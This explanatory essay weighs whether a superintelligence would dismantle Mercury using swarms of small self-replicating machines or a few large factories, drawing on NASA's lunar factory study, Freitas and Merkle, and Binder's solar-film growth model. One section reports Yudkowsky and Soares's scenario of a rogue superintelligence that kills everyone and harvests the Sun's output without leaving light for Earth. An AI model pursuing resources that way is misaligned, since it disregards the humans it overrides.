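# Whether a superintelligence would engineer planets with many small probes or a few large systems

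## The question and the terms it needs

For decades physicists and engineers have speculated about taking planets apart and using the material to build around a star. Nobody has made a machine that could begin such work, so the literature consists of calculations, design sketches and arguments. In much of the recent writing, the work is done by a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including engineering. Writers disagree about whether such a system would find it most efficient to use many small autonomous machines, a few very large installations, or a mixture that changes as the work proceeds.

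The disagreement arose on the forum LessWrong, in the comments under *How to take over the universe in three easy steps*, the script of a video by the educational channel Rational Animations (2022). The video popularises *Eternity in six hours*, a paper in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg plan how to dismantle Mercury. One commenter thought that the effort of coordinating the machines would grow exponentially with their number and make vast swarms unworkable. Another answered that flocks of birds and swarms of drones coordinate well because each member attends only to its surroundings and to broad trends. A dispute over those examples followed. Later in the thread, someone calculated how fast the digging would have to go. That commenter was sure that a superintelligence could find a way to do it, and equally sure that "a flock of duck-sized probes nibbling it to death" would not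 be the best way.

The doubt about coordination concerns the number of machines, while the doubt about digging speed, as the commenter saw it, concerns how small each one is. A million excavators the size of ships might dig fast enough and still be hard to coordinate.

### Four questions in one phrase

The choice between many small probes and a few large systems combines four separate questions: how big each unit (a separately built machine) is, how many units there are, whether they can build copies of themselves, and whether one centre directs them or each acts on local information.

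The size and number of machines depend on each other only if their total mass is fixed. Suppose, arbitrarily, that the machines working on Mercury total a thousandth of the planet's mass, or 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg. If each machine weighs a kilogram, there are 3.3 × 10²⁰ of them. If each weighs 500 tons, the mass that Rational Animations give for a self-replicating lunar factory that NASA designed in 1980, there are still 660 trillion. If there were only a thousand machines, each would have the mass of a solid rock some 60 kilometres across. A job of this size would therefore involve an enormous number of machines even if each were a factory that we would call large today.

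The finished product can also be large as a whole and made of many parts. A megastructure is an artificial object or system at least as large as a planet, whether in one piece or many. The best-known example is the Dyson swarm, many separate solar collectors around a star that together capture much of its light. Rational Animations describes the easiest version as lightweight mirrors that focus sunlight on points where heat engines or solar cells turn it into useful work. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) quotes the astrophysicist Brian Lacki, who notes that such swarms need a large number of elements "practically by definition". The elements' orbits must also tilt at many different angles to catch light leaving the star in every direction. Each collector could still be any size, from as small as a window to as wide as a country.

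Self-replication is a separate matter. A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a colony of machines, that builds a working copy of itself from local materials and energy. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, and spacefaring versions are often called von Neumann probes. Their main attraction, according to *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), is exponential growth, because each copy makes further copies. Self-replicating machines need not be tiny, and earlier designs for interstellar replicators weighed hundreds to thousands of tons. Rational Animations take NASA's 500 tons as a reasonable upper limit. Their lower limit is a molecular assembler designed by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, which has a mass of about 10⁻¹⁸ kg, making the upper limit about 5 × 10²³ times the lower one. A small replicator can also produce something very large, just as an acorn weighing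 about a gram grows into an oak.

No single machine in a self-replicating system needs to be able to copy itself. The system in *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) starts with several types of robots and probes, which explore a planetary system and gather metals and volatile substances. A "slow assembler" travels with them and refines those materials into components for a factory. Once the factory is built, the colony gathers resources for as long as it needs and then sends new probes to nearby stars. The colony replicates only as a whole, since none of its robots can make another robot. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) contains a similar judgement that any practically useful replicator would need considerable computing power, sophisticated manufacturing and a whole infrastructure around it. Partial self-replication is one way to reduce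 these requirements, with the system making more and more of its own parts as the infrastructure grows. The self-copying robots that researchers had built by 2018 assembled their copies from prefabricated parts, which leaves out the mining and most of the manufacturing.

The number of decision-makers can't be inferred from the number of machines. One computer could steer a billion machines, and a single installation the size of a city could run on thousands of controllers without central direction. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on why an AI might consume the Sun for computing power, describes a "coordinated regime" in which many agents behave like a single one and plan together for the long run.

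### The scale of the task

Mercury is the standard test case. It has a mass of about 3.3 × 10²³ kg, and its binding energy, the energy needed to pull all of its matter apart against its own gravity, is about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. For a sphere of uniform density the formula is

*U* = 3*GM*² / 5*R*

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass and *R* the radius, 2,440 km for Mercury. An article in Communications of the ACM rounds the result to 2 × 10³⁰ joules.

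This comes to about 5.4 megajoules per kilogram of the planet's mass, or 1.5 kilowatt-hours, about what an electric kettle uses in three-quarters of an hour. The first kilogram off the surface takes more, about 9 megajoules, and the last takes almost none, because gravity weakens as the planet shrinks. The difficulty is the planet's total mass. At humanity's present rate of energy use, roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, the lifting alone would take about three billion years. The Sun's full output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts would supply the same energy in 79 minutes, but a builder would have all of that output only after finishing the swarm it was dismantling Mercury to build. At the start it would have only the power from its first few panels, which is why so much of the literature deals with growth.

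Most designs use a mass driver, an electromagnetic track, to launch material off the planet. Coils along the track switch on and off in a precise sequence, and their magnetic fields accelerate the load until it leaves the end. A load launched from Mercury must leave the track at about 4.25 kilometres per second to escape the planet's gravity. The track stays on the ground and can be reused, whereas a rocket has to lift its own fuel as well as its cargo.

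The binding energy is the minimum energy needed to take a planet apart. It excludes the energy used for digging and refining, and everything the machines lose as waste heat. It is the same for a swarm of small probes as for a dozen city-sized machines, so it gives no reason to prefer either design. If one design needs less energy than the other, the difference must come from the energy used beyond this minimum.

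### Who expects such projects, and why

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and the book's story ends with one working on the scale of stars. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page of the online supplement, they say the exact technologies are hard to predict, but they think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would operate close to the physical limits. Their examples include star lifting, which means drawing hydrogen out of a star and fusing it in a reactor that captures almost all of the energy, and a vast computer powered by a star. They think the consequences of a rogue superintelligence would very likely reach beyond one planet, but they give no timetable.

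The motive they have in mind is resources. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI whose goals are better served by more energy need not choose between the Sun and the Earth's biosphere, since it can harvest both. In a series of Twitter posts, Yudkowsky assumes a shell of collectors around the Sun and asks only whether its owner would leave a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth. The owner would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. For a man with $170 billion, the same proportion is $77, and Yudkowsky points out that such a man does not hand $77 to whoever asks. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) makes a more general argument. Once technology reaches its fundamental limits, a civilisation can become more capable only by using more resources. Most civilisations might still choose not to expand, but the few that did would end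 up with nearly everything.

These arguments support the view that a superintelligence whose goals have no natural stopping point would have reason to build in space if it could. An AI that wanted something modest, and could tell when it had it, would have little use for a planet's worth of mirrors.

Predictions about when a superintelligence could do this vary far more. Denain and Ho (2026) quote one of the boldest in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, a July essay for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent technologies far faster than humans could. Cotra thinks they will likely develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light a year or two into that process. Denain and Ho add Dyson swarms when they describe the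 wider view, but Cotra's passage does not mention them.

Denain and Ho find two steps in this reasoning. The first, which they consider quite plausible, is that AIs will improve very quickly once they do all AI research themselves. The second is that enough highly capable workers can then build almost anything within a couple of years. Denain and Ho doubt that anyone has checked the second step, because it depends on how hard each technology is, and few people have tried to work that out for a Dyson swarm.

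In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to expect fast growth. A trained AI can copy itself onto as many computers as are available, and they estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's model GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. An AI could also take over human factories and laboratories and use them to build better ones. The first reason applies to minds, which can be copied in minutes, but not to physical equipment such as excavators. *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, expects physical industry to start growing later than machine intelligence and to grow more slowly, although the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra argues that AI able to sustain and enlarge its own population without people is nearly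 imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee replies that it might never come.

The choice between small and large machines depends less on when a superintelligence arrives than this dispute might suggest, because Mercury's gravity and the Sun's output will be the same in 2300 as in 2030.

### Exploratory engineering

Most of this literature uses exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows before anyone can build it. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is an example. According to Rational Animations, the plan assumes that human technology can replicate any process in the natural world and that machines can take over any task a person can do. A LessWrong commenter objected that nobody is about to replicate a neutron star or a black hole, and suggested limiting the first assumption to some natural processes. The narrower version is enough to show that self-copying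 is possible, since every living thing does it, but not that a machine of metal and silicon could copy itself on Mercury, using only local rock and without air or liquid water.

Denain and Ho want exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. They would define one technology concretely and state how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control. They would then estimate the time or resources the job would take. They know of one public example, Damon Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*. Binder designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and the system could double in weeks.

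Denain and Ho partly accept the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would design, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. They reason instead from a weaker builder, a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If these AIs could build a given technology within a few years, then a billion much smarter ones could too, and nobody needs to know how the smarter ones think. If the weaker AIs probably could not, the exercise at least shows which further abilities the dispute depends on.

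The reply is adequate for the question of whether something can be done. It doesn't settle whether small machines beat large ones, because a design that works may not be the best, and a superintelligence might find a better one that no human has considered. Physical limits help more with this second question than sample designs do. A beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's next move but knows that a bishop will stay on its own colour. Binder's study gives an example of such a limit: if a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, it needs at least ten days to supply the energy for another panel. A cleverer designer can make a panel that takes less energy to build, but the minimum copying time will still be that energy divided by the panel's daily yield. A calculation that uses such limits to rule out a whole class of machines therefore deserves more trust than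 one that picks the best machine.

Denain and Ho also point to cases in which foresight succeeded. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach the necessary speeds. The equation Tsiolkovsky derived is

Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

where Δ*v* is the speed gained, *v*ₑ the speed of the exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the rocket's mass before and after it burns its fuel. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. To reach the Earth's escape speed of 11.2, a rocket that burns them must start at about 13 times its final mass, which is difficult but possible. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, the ratio is about 73,000. The other case is Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay radio, television and telephone signals through three satellites that keep fixed positions above the equator, which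 came about 19 years before the real thing.

Denain and Ho admit that they selected both examples, and that the record might look much worse if the failures were visible too. Two successes out of an unknown number of attempts don't establish a success rate. They add that futurists' forecasts have a better record than many people suppose, and that finding a workable path is easier than predicting the year someone will take it.

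Clarke's case also bears on the choice of machine. He was right about the orbit and the coverage, but he pictured the relays as large stations with crews aboard, and the satellites that did the work were small and uncrewed. Since 2019 SpaceX has put thousands more into low orbits, where they share the job. Clarke's physics was sound and showed that relays could work, but it didn't determine their size or number.

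### Five criteria

"Efficient" can mean several things for a project like this, so comparing designs takes at least five measures. Time runs from the first machine to the finished structure and includes the period in which the machines multiply. Energy covers how much each kilogram requires above the binding-energy minimum, and how soon the builder has power available. Material covers the share of the planet that ends up in machinery instead of product, and any scarce elements the machines require. Reliability covers the effects of breakdowns. Losing one unit barely affects a fleet of a million, while a breakdown may stop a single plant altogether, but the fleet has breakdowns all the time and must clear away the wreckage. Control is the signalling and computing that keep the machines on one plan. Light crosses Mercury in 16 thousandths of a second but takes more than six minutes to cross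 Mercury's orbit, so a central controller could direct every digger on the planet but would always have outdated information about the swarm.

The measures conflict, and how a builder weighs them depends on what it wants. A builder that needs power soon will wear out machines and waste metal to get it. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* gives a reason to hurry, which is that the universe's expansion is accelerating, so the amount of matter anyone can still reach shrinks over time. But that loss takes billions of years, so a builder with only this reason to hurry could spend an extra decade on Mercury and lose almost nothing.

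## How machines that copy themselves grow, and whether small ones grow faster

The time a builder needs depends mostly on how fast its machines multiply. In the 1940s John von Neumann worked out what a machine must have to build another like itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the best-known version, the "kinematic machine". It sits in a sea of spare parts and has an arm, a way to move, and a memory tape of instructions. The machine picks up a part with its arm and checks whether it is the one the tape specifies. If so, it joins the part to those it already has, and if not, it puts the part back. When it has assembled a complete physical duplicate, it copies its tape onto the duplicate's blank one and switches the duplicate on.

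The machine uses the tape in two separate ways. It first follows the tape as instructions for construction, then copies it mark by mark without interpreting it. Because the copying requires no interpretation, the tape needn't contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Cells use their DNA in the same two ways. Von Neumann's formal proof covered only an abstract model, a grid of squares that change state by fixed rules, but that was enough to show that self-reproduction involves no logical contradiction.

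Assuming a sea of ready-made parts makes copying easier than it would be on Mercury, where a builder would have to mine rock, refine it and shape it into parts first.

### A copying machine or a growing factory

Freitas and Zachary distinguish two ways machines can multiply. In unit replication, a complete machine copies itself. In unit growth, a machine or factory adds to its mass while keeping its overall design. NASA's 1980 summer study produced a detailed plan for unit growth. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), part of the study's report, describes a 100-ton seed on the Moon that uses only local resources and established methods to process them. Rational Animations give a mass five times as large for the same factory.

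The seed unfolds into a disc 120 metres across, under a canopy of solar cells that supplies about 1.7 megawatts. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots, which are modified front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc, haul soil in and carry slag back out. A chemical plant extracts useful elements with hydrofluoric acid, a fabrication plant casts parts and trims them with lasers, and an assembly plant puts them together. The robots locate themselves by radio beacon, and a central computer directs smaller computers in each sector. The seed takes a year to unpack and then makes 100 tons of its own components a year.

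How fast it then grows depends on when new machinery starts work. If every factory finishes a whole copy before the copy does anything, the total doubles each year. Ten years after landing there would be 512 seeds' worth of factory, making about 51,000 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary also consider a case in which all the available machinery works together on the next addition, so that each addition comes into use sooner. The time in years to reach *N* seeds' worth is then

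*T* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*

because *N* seeds working together need only 1/*N* of a year to make one more. The total now multiplies by about 2.7 a year instead of 2. Output reaches roughly a million tons a year after ten years and 4 billion after eighteen, which Freitas and Zachary put at about the industrial output of all humanity at the time.

This advantage favours a colony of specialised machines over a population of solitary copiers. A new excavator can start digging the day it leaves the assembly plant, but a von Neumann machine can do nothing until it is finished. Solitary copiers could match the colony only by working together on each copy, which would effectively make them a colony.

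In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt designed a colony of much smaller machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes it as a field of solar panels in a desert, tended by robots called auxons that are 10 to 30 centimetres long. Some scrape up an inch of dirt, and others carry it to electric ovens, shape the metal and silicon that come out, or fit the parts into place. There is about one robot for every 10 square metres, and the population doubles every three to six months.

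No auxon can copy itself. The robots run on an electrified ceramic track laid out in a grid one metre by one metre, and kilns 8 metres long make new sections of the track. The smallest thing that can reproduce is the whole field, including the kilns. Lackner and Wendt's design therefore combines small units with a large replicator, which the phrase "many small probes" tends to obscure. The design is also incomplete. Its ovens separate the ten most common elements in desert soil, at up to 2,300 °C, but as Freitas and Merkle point out, Lackner and Wendt never listed which elements the auxons would contain.

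### Closure and the smallest seed

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating system can supply for itself. To test a design, Freitas and Zachary break the factory down on paper into all its components and ask whether it can make every one of them, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. Any gap calls for another machine, which has parts of its own that something must make. Suppose each part on the list adds *r* new parts on average. A list that starts with *N* parts then grows to

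*N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + … = *N* / (1 − *r*)

if *r* is less than one. At *r* = 0.9 the final list is ten times as long as the original. If *r* is one or more, the list never ends and no finite factory can copy itself.

Closure sets a minimum size for a seed, because the seed must contain at least one of every machine on the final list, and many industrial processes work badly in miniature. The lunar factory's acid plant needs at least a ton of equipment, and the design includes two at 1.25 tons each. The chip-making plant weighs an estimated 7 tons. Freitas and Zachary found that many subsystems could not be made much smaller without a redesign.

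The other reasons for choosing 100 tons had little to do with engineering limits. It was roughly what four Apollo missions could land, it fell among the estimates in earlier studies, and a former NASA administrator had used the figure in speeches. Freitas and Zachary say that nobody knows the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. Their figure is evidence that the chemical processes of 1980 were hard to shrink, but it isn't a lower limit for every possible technology.

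The choice of elements matters as much as the choice of machines. For each element, Freitas and Zachary define an extraction ratio

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the finished machinery, *I* its share of the soil, and *E* the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. *R* is the number of kilograms of soil that the factory must process to obtain enough of that element for one kilogram of machinery. The scarcest element, relative to need, sets the figure for the whole factory. A factory with the same 84 elements as American industry needs 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of itself. The lunar design gets by with 18 elements and needs 45. In both cases the first 90 per cent of closure is cheap, at 14 kilograms or less, and nearly all the digging is for the last tenth.

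For a single factory on the Moon, Freitas and Zachary suggest importing that last 5 or 10 per cent from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as chips and precision bearings. This soon becomes unworkable as the factory multiplies. After twenty doublings, a 100-ton seed weighs about 100 million tons, and at 95 per cent closure, 5 million tons of that is imported parts. A builder that means to dismantle a planet therefore needs to make all of its own parts, from a short list of elements.

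In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, a July 2026 essay on the site Centauri Dreams, Peter Marinko questions whether anyone has come near it. Marinko, a career industrial process engineer, thinks that writers skip over the hardest part with a phrase about mining local material. On Earth, processing plants concentrate ore with water, air and gravity, then smelt it with carbon or hydrogen in furnaces whose heat-resistant linings are themselves made in furnaces. Even wire insulation is nearly always a polymer made from oil. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through such a loop, from raw regolith to furnace linings, as a process flowsheet, and he asks readers for one.

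Freitas and Merkle report that the NASA team aimed for 100 per cent closure in materials, parts and energy, and included chip-making in the seed for that reason. Marinko mistakenly writes that the study assumed 90 to 96 per cent, with the rest sent from home, a range that comes from earlier studies. The error does little to weaken his argument, because the 7-ton chip plant was an estimate on paper and a modern one, as he says, draws on tens of thousands of specialised inputs.

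Readers answered some of his points. Several noted that carbon compounds are common in asteroids, so a chemical plant could make polymers without oil. One thought that glass or silicon dioxide would insulate wires well enough at low voltages, and another that metal floating in space might be melted without touching a furnace wall. A commenter who wrote as a chip-industry insider agreed that semiconductors were by far the biggest obstacle and said that space would need a better process than today's. Another reader thought the flowsheets would not be hard to draw up, but nobody produced one.

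Some of these answers wouldn't help on Mercury, where molten metal can't float. The planet has 38 per cent of the Earth's surface gravity, so methods that depend on heavy grains settling would work better there than on an asteroid. It has no air for combustion and no rivers for washing ore. Marinko accepts that physics permits self-replication. His doubts are about how heavy the first seed must be and how long its development takes, and they apply most strongly to small seeds, which have the least room for many different machines.

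### Counting the doublings

A self-copying system that starts with mass *m* reaches mass *M* after log₂(*M*/*m*) doublings. Reaching the mass of Mercury takes about 61 doublings from 100 tons and about 83 from 30 grams, roughly the weight of a mouse. The lighter seed therefore finishes first only if its doubling time is less than about three quarters of the heavier one's. This is a small disadvantage for a seed three million times lighter. At a doubling a week, it and its copies would weigh 100 tons after 22 doublings, or about five months.

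Each doubling takes the same time but processes about twice as much material as the one before. The system processes half of all the mass in the last doubling and 99.9 per cent of it in the last ten. A builder could therefore use a fast but wasteful design for the first fifty doublings and lose almost no material. The machines in use at the end determine how much energy the project takes and how much of the planet ends up as slag or scrap.

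Factories like NASA's, however, could not double 61 times on the surface of Mercury. The lunar seed has a mass of about 9 kilograms per square metre. At that density, factories would cover Mercury after about 33 doublings. They would then weigh 660 billion tons, or one part in 500 million of the planet's mass. The other 28 doublings would have to happen underground, in stacked layers or in orbit. Smaller machines would face the same limit, because it depends on the mass per square metre, not the number of machines.

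Growth can slow long before the ground runs out. If identical hexagonal factories each build copies against their own sides, after a few rounds the ones in the middle have neighbours on every side and no room to add more. Freitas and Merkle report that exponential growth stops after three generations for triangular factories, four for square ones and five for hexagonal ones. After that, only factories at the edge can reproduce. The length of the edge rises with the square root of the area, so the total grows as the square of the number of generations. A single colony whose edge advanced by one 120-metre factory a year would take about 64,000 years to reach the far side of Mercury, while one that doubled every year would cover the planet in 33 years.

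Transport solves most of this problem. Freitas and Zachary reply that the inner factories can keep contributing to growth if roads bring them raw material and carry their products to the edge. A disc 1,000 kilometres wide that doubled its area in a year would have to expand its edge by about 570 metres a day, which is fast for construction but well within a truck's speed. The colony can also send seeds to distant sites, so that many discs grow at once and don't meet until the planet is nearly full. Both solutions need machines that can haul heavy loads a long way, and a 30-gram robot is poorly suited to that.

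### The case that smaller machines copy faster

The lighter seed has to copy itself only about a third faster to make up for its late start. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed the idea of molecular manufacturing in the 1992 book *Nanosystems*, gave a reason to expect a much larger speedup. If an arm is half the size in every dimension and its tip moves at the same speed, it completes each motion in half the time. It handles twice as many parts an hour, each with an eighth of the volume. The arm also has an eighth of the mass, so each kilogram of machinery produces twice as much.

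Freitas and Merkle illustrate this with a factory that Merkle designed on the same principle. A final module takes 100 seconds to join eight half-metre blocks into a one-metre product. Four modules of half the size supply the blocks, each finishing one in 50 seconds, and sixteen smaller modules supply those four. About thirty such stages lead from parts a nanometre across to a product a metre across. The factory would occupy 16 cubic metres and could produce its own volume in about 1,600 seconds. Adding a larger stage multiplies the factory's mass by eight but its output by only four, which doubles the copying time. Copying time therefore rises with the cube root of mass. By that rule, a 30-gram replicator would copy itself about 150 times as fast as a 100-ton one.

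Living things show a similar trend. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, most of them only designs, and drew a line on which time rises with the fourth root of mass. The 30-gram replicator would copy itself about 43 times faster than the 100-ton one if both fell on that line. They conclude that replicators a metre or more across would need months or years to copy themselves unless they used nanoscale manufacturing.

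The chart is better evidence about animals than about machines. Its point for the lunar factory uses a one-year copying time that the NASA team chose as a trial value, so that point can't confirm a law about how fast factories copy themselves. The chart's line would put that factory's copying time at about ten years. One artificial replicator that was built, a Lego robot, started with finished bricks and copied itself far faster than expected for its mass. Freitas and Merkle explain that copying time also depends on how many parts a machine has and how much of the work somebody has already done for it.

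The boldest forecasts also draw on biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) starts from present industry, where a large factory takes one to three years to build and Tesla's in Shanghai took ten months. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years and spent three quarters of their effort on doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years. The paper then treats living replicators as a proof of concept for doubling in days or weeks. A commenter on Forethought's essay *The Industrial Explosion* gives the example of fruit flies, which can double their total mass every one to three days. Another participant in that discussion mentions duckweed, a tiny floating plant that makes its own food from sunlight and doubles about as fast.

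Drexler's argument has a gap that the examples of plants and flies don't fill. Szabo (1994) relays Tim May's objection that estimates like his count molecules, joints and frequencies for operations nobody has specified in detail. They also count motions without accounting for the energy needed to make each kilogram of product.

### Energy per kilogram and power per kilogram

A simple formula brings energy in. Suppose making one kilogram of machinery takes *e* joules, and each kilogram of existing machinery can put *p* watts to work. A machine of mass *m* then produces *pm*/*e* kilograms a second. To process its own mass it needs

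*t* = *m* ÷ (*pm*/*e*) = *e*/*p*

which is its own-mass production time. If new machinery starts work at once, the total doubles in 0.69 times that.

A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* estimated that present-day industrial equipment takes around 100 megajoules per kilogram to make and uses 1 to 10 watts per kilogram. At 10 watts per kilogram, a machine would take 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, to produce its own mass in new equipment. At 1 watt per kilogram, it would take a little over three years. These times assume that no machine stands idle and that nearly all output goes into further growth, and they leave out the power stations. If power stations take as much energy per kilogram to make as the machines they supply, and deliver as much power per kilogram as those machines use, the system needs equal masses of each and the times double.

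The mass *m* cancels out of the formula, so a small machine copies itself faster than a large one only if it takes less energy per kilogram to make or handles more power per kilogram. Drexler's small arms handle more power per kilogram because they move more often. But Merkle's factory would have to run at over 60 kilowatts per kilogram, thousands of times the figure for present equipment, to make its own mass in 1,600 seconds at 100 megajoules per kilogram. It would also need a source for that power and a way to remove the heat.

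The commenter used the same reasoning to explain why organisms multiply so quickly. Most of them eat compounds that other organisms have already made, and use around 1 megajoule per kilogram, while a factory that starts from rock uses about 100. The commenter added that small machines have plenty of surface for cooling only while they stay apart. A pile of them sheds heat no better than a single large machine of the same size and shape.

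The commenter's last argument was about idle equipment. An excavator doesn't carry a refinery to make its own fuel, so nearly all of its mass digs. A microbe has to carry its whole factory inside it, and much of that factory is idle at any moment. All the factory's parts must also survive in the same conditions, which is why no organism smelts steel. In return, microbes can repair themselves anywhere, though a broken excavator can go to a workshop if one is nearby.

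Another participant pointed to duckweed as an apparent counterexample, because it makes its own food and still doubles in days. The commenter cited measured doubling times of 1.34 to 4.54 days and gave two explanations. Duckweed is little more than a floating leaf, so it has no trunk or deep roots to build. It also takes carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from water, so it never has to break rock apart. The commenter ranked raw materials by the energy needed to use them, with living matter lowest at a few megajoules per kilogram, gases and solutions next at some tens, and solid rock highest.

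That accounts for only part of duckweed's lead. Dry plant matter contains about 17 megajoules per kilogram, a sixth of the energy needed to make a kilogram of machinery. A plant that doubles in 1.34 days must therefore store energy at around 100 watts per kilogram of dry mass, ten times the best figure for present equipment. So duckweed grows about six times faster than the best industrial case because its material takes less energy to make, and another ten times faster because it has more power per kilogram. The first advantage is of no use on Mercury, which has no biosphere and practically no air. The second might be useful there, because it comes from the thinness of leaves, which catch sunlight over their whole area with very little mass, and a thin object can also be large.

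The solar design in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* takes that approach. Damon Binder, a physicist by training, starts from panels that resemble the plastic film farmers lay over their fields. They weigh 100 grams per square metre, including steel staples, and need to last only one year. Today's panels are heavy mainly because they must last outdoors for decades, and an industry that doubles every few weeks doesn't need them to last that long. Each square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts averaged over day and night, so it takes just over a day to recover the energy used to make the film alone.

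Most of the remaining time comes from everything around the panels. Batteries and local wiring bring the payback time to 4.3 days, and transmission over 1,000 kilometres to 10.4. The factories that make the equipment take energy to build as well, and in a fast-growing economy they haven't been running long enough to spread that cost thinly. Binder writes the growth rate λ as the solution of

λ (*T*₀ + *S*λ) = 1

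where *T*₀ is the payback time if factories cost nothing and *S* measures how much energy they tie up. For the 1,000-kilometre system *T*₀ is 10.4 days and *S* is 154 square days, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for construction delays raises it to 16. Even with twelve days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain, Binder's designs could double in somewhere between ten days and a month.

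| System | Energy (MJ/kg) | Power (W/kg) | Own-mass production time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present equipment, low power | 100 | 1 | 3.2 years |
| NASA's lunar factory | 540 | 17 | 1 year |
| Present equipment, high power | 100 | 10 | 3.9 months |
| Duckweed, dry mass | 17 | 100 | 1.9 days |
| Binder's solar film alone | 41 | 400 | 1.2 days |
| Merkle's staged factory | 100 | 62,500 | 27 minutes |

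In the table, the figure for the energy the lunar factory needs to copy itself comes from its planned power and the assumption that copying takes a year. The power listed for Merkle's factory is what it would need if copying itself took as much energy as making present equipment. No known machine of that kind reaches that power.

Binder's result is an upper limit on speed, because it covers the energy supply and not the whole economy. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips might take longer, and found them harder to estimate from physical principles. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Binder's work showed such an expansion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. On Mercury, sunlight is nearly seven times as strong as at the Earth's distance, and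 the film would not need protection from rain. But half of the energy needed to make the film goes into polymers, which again raises Marinko's question about where the carbon comes from, and a night on Mercury lasts 88 days, far too long for Binder's batteries.

Nanotechnology would speed up growth less than Drexler's argument suggests. Binder points out that its batteries would depend on the same chemical bonds as ordinary ones, and its cables on the same laws of conduction, so a nanotechnological economy that moved power across a country would still take weeks to double. If every machine ran on sunlight it collected itself, Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days. That advantage comes from avoiding cables, which a large factory under its own solar canopy also does.

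### When to stop copying and build something bigger

A replicator can stop copying itself before the job is done. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* models a replicator that takes *s* basic operations to build and has *n* arms, each performing *a* operations a second. It copies itself in *g* = *s*/(*na*) seconds. Doubling the arms doesn't shorten this time if it also doubles the operations needed to build the machine. But specialised arms are simpler and faster, so an assembly line can beat a general-purpose robot as long as every station has work to do.

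Hall then asks when the machines should stop copying and start on the real job. If the job takes *S* operations and they copy for *k* generations first, the total time, measured in generations, is

*k* + *S* / (*s* × 2ᵏ)

The first term grows with *k* while the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when *s* × 2ᵏ is 0.69 times *S*, so the machines should keep copying until building the whole fleet would take 69 per cent as much work as the job itself.

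The rule gives surprisingly large fleets for Mercury. If machinery takes 100 megajoules per kilogram to build and makes its own mass in a year, the best fleet has almost 4 per cent of Mercury's mass, counting only the 5.4 megajoules per kilogram needed to lift the planet away. A 100-ton seed would then finish both growing and lifting in about 58 years. A fleet with a thousandth of the planet's mass would be ready after 51 years but would need another 54 to lift the planet. These figures assume unlimited power and room, which the surface limit rules out, but they show how much time a builder loses by stopping growth early.

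Small self-copying machines can also build a larger factory that copies itself faster. Hall compares two hypothetical molecular machines. A bare robot arm with a controller has about 10 million atoms and copies itself in 28 hours. A factory with a hundred kinds of assembly line has 2 trillion atoms and copies itself in two thousandths of a second. One arm alone would take over 600 years to build the factory. If the arm and its copies first replicate for 17 generations, the resulting 131,072 arms would finish the factory 21 and a half days after the start.

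Intermediate designs shorten this further. Suppose each design in a series takes 5.8 times as much work to build as the one before but copies itself twice as fast. The best plan is then to run each design for two generations and build one unit of the next. If the first step takes 100 hours, the second takes 50 and the third 25, so the whole series takes less than 200 hours however many designs it contains. Hall notes that all the designs must be ready almost at the start. Human engineers would need far longer to produce them than the construction would take. A superintelligence might produce them in time, but it would still have to find out whether its untested designs worked.

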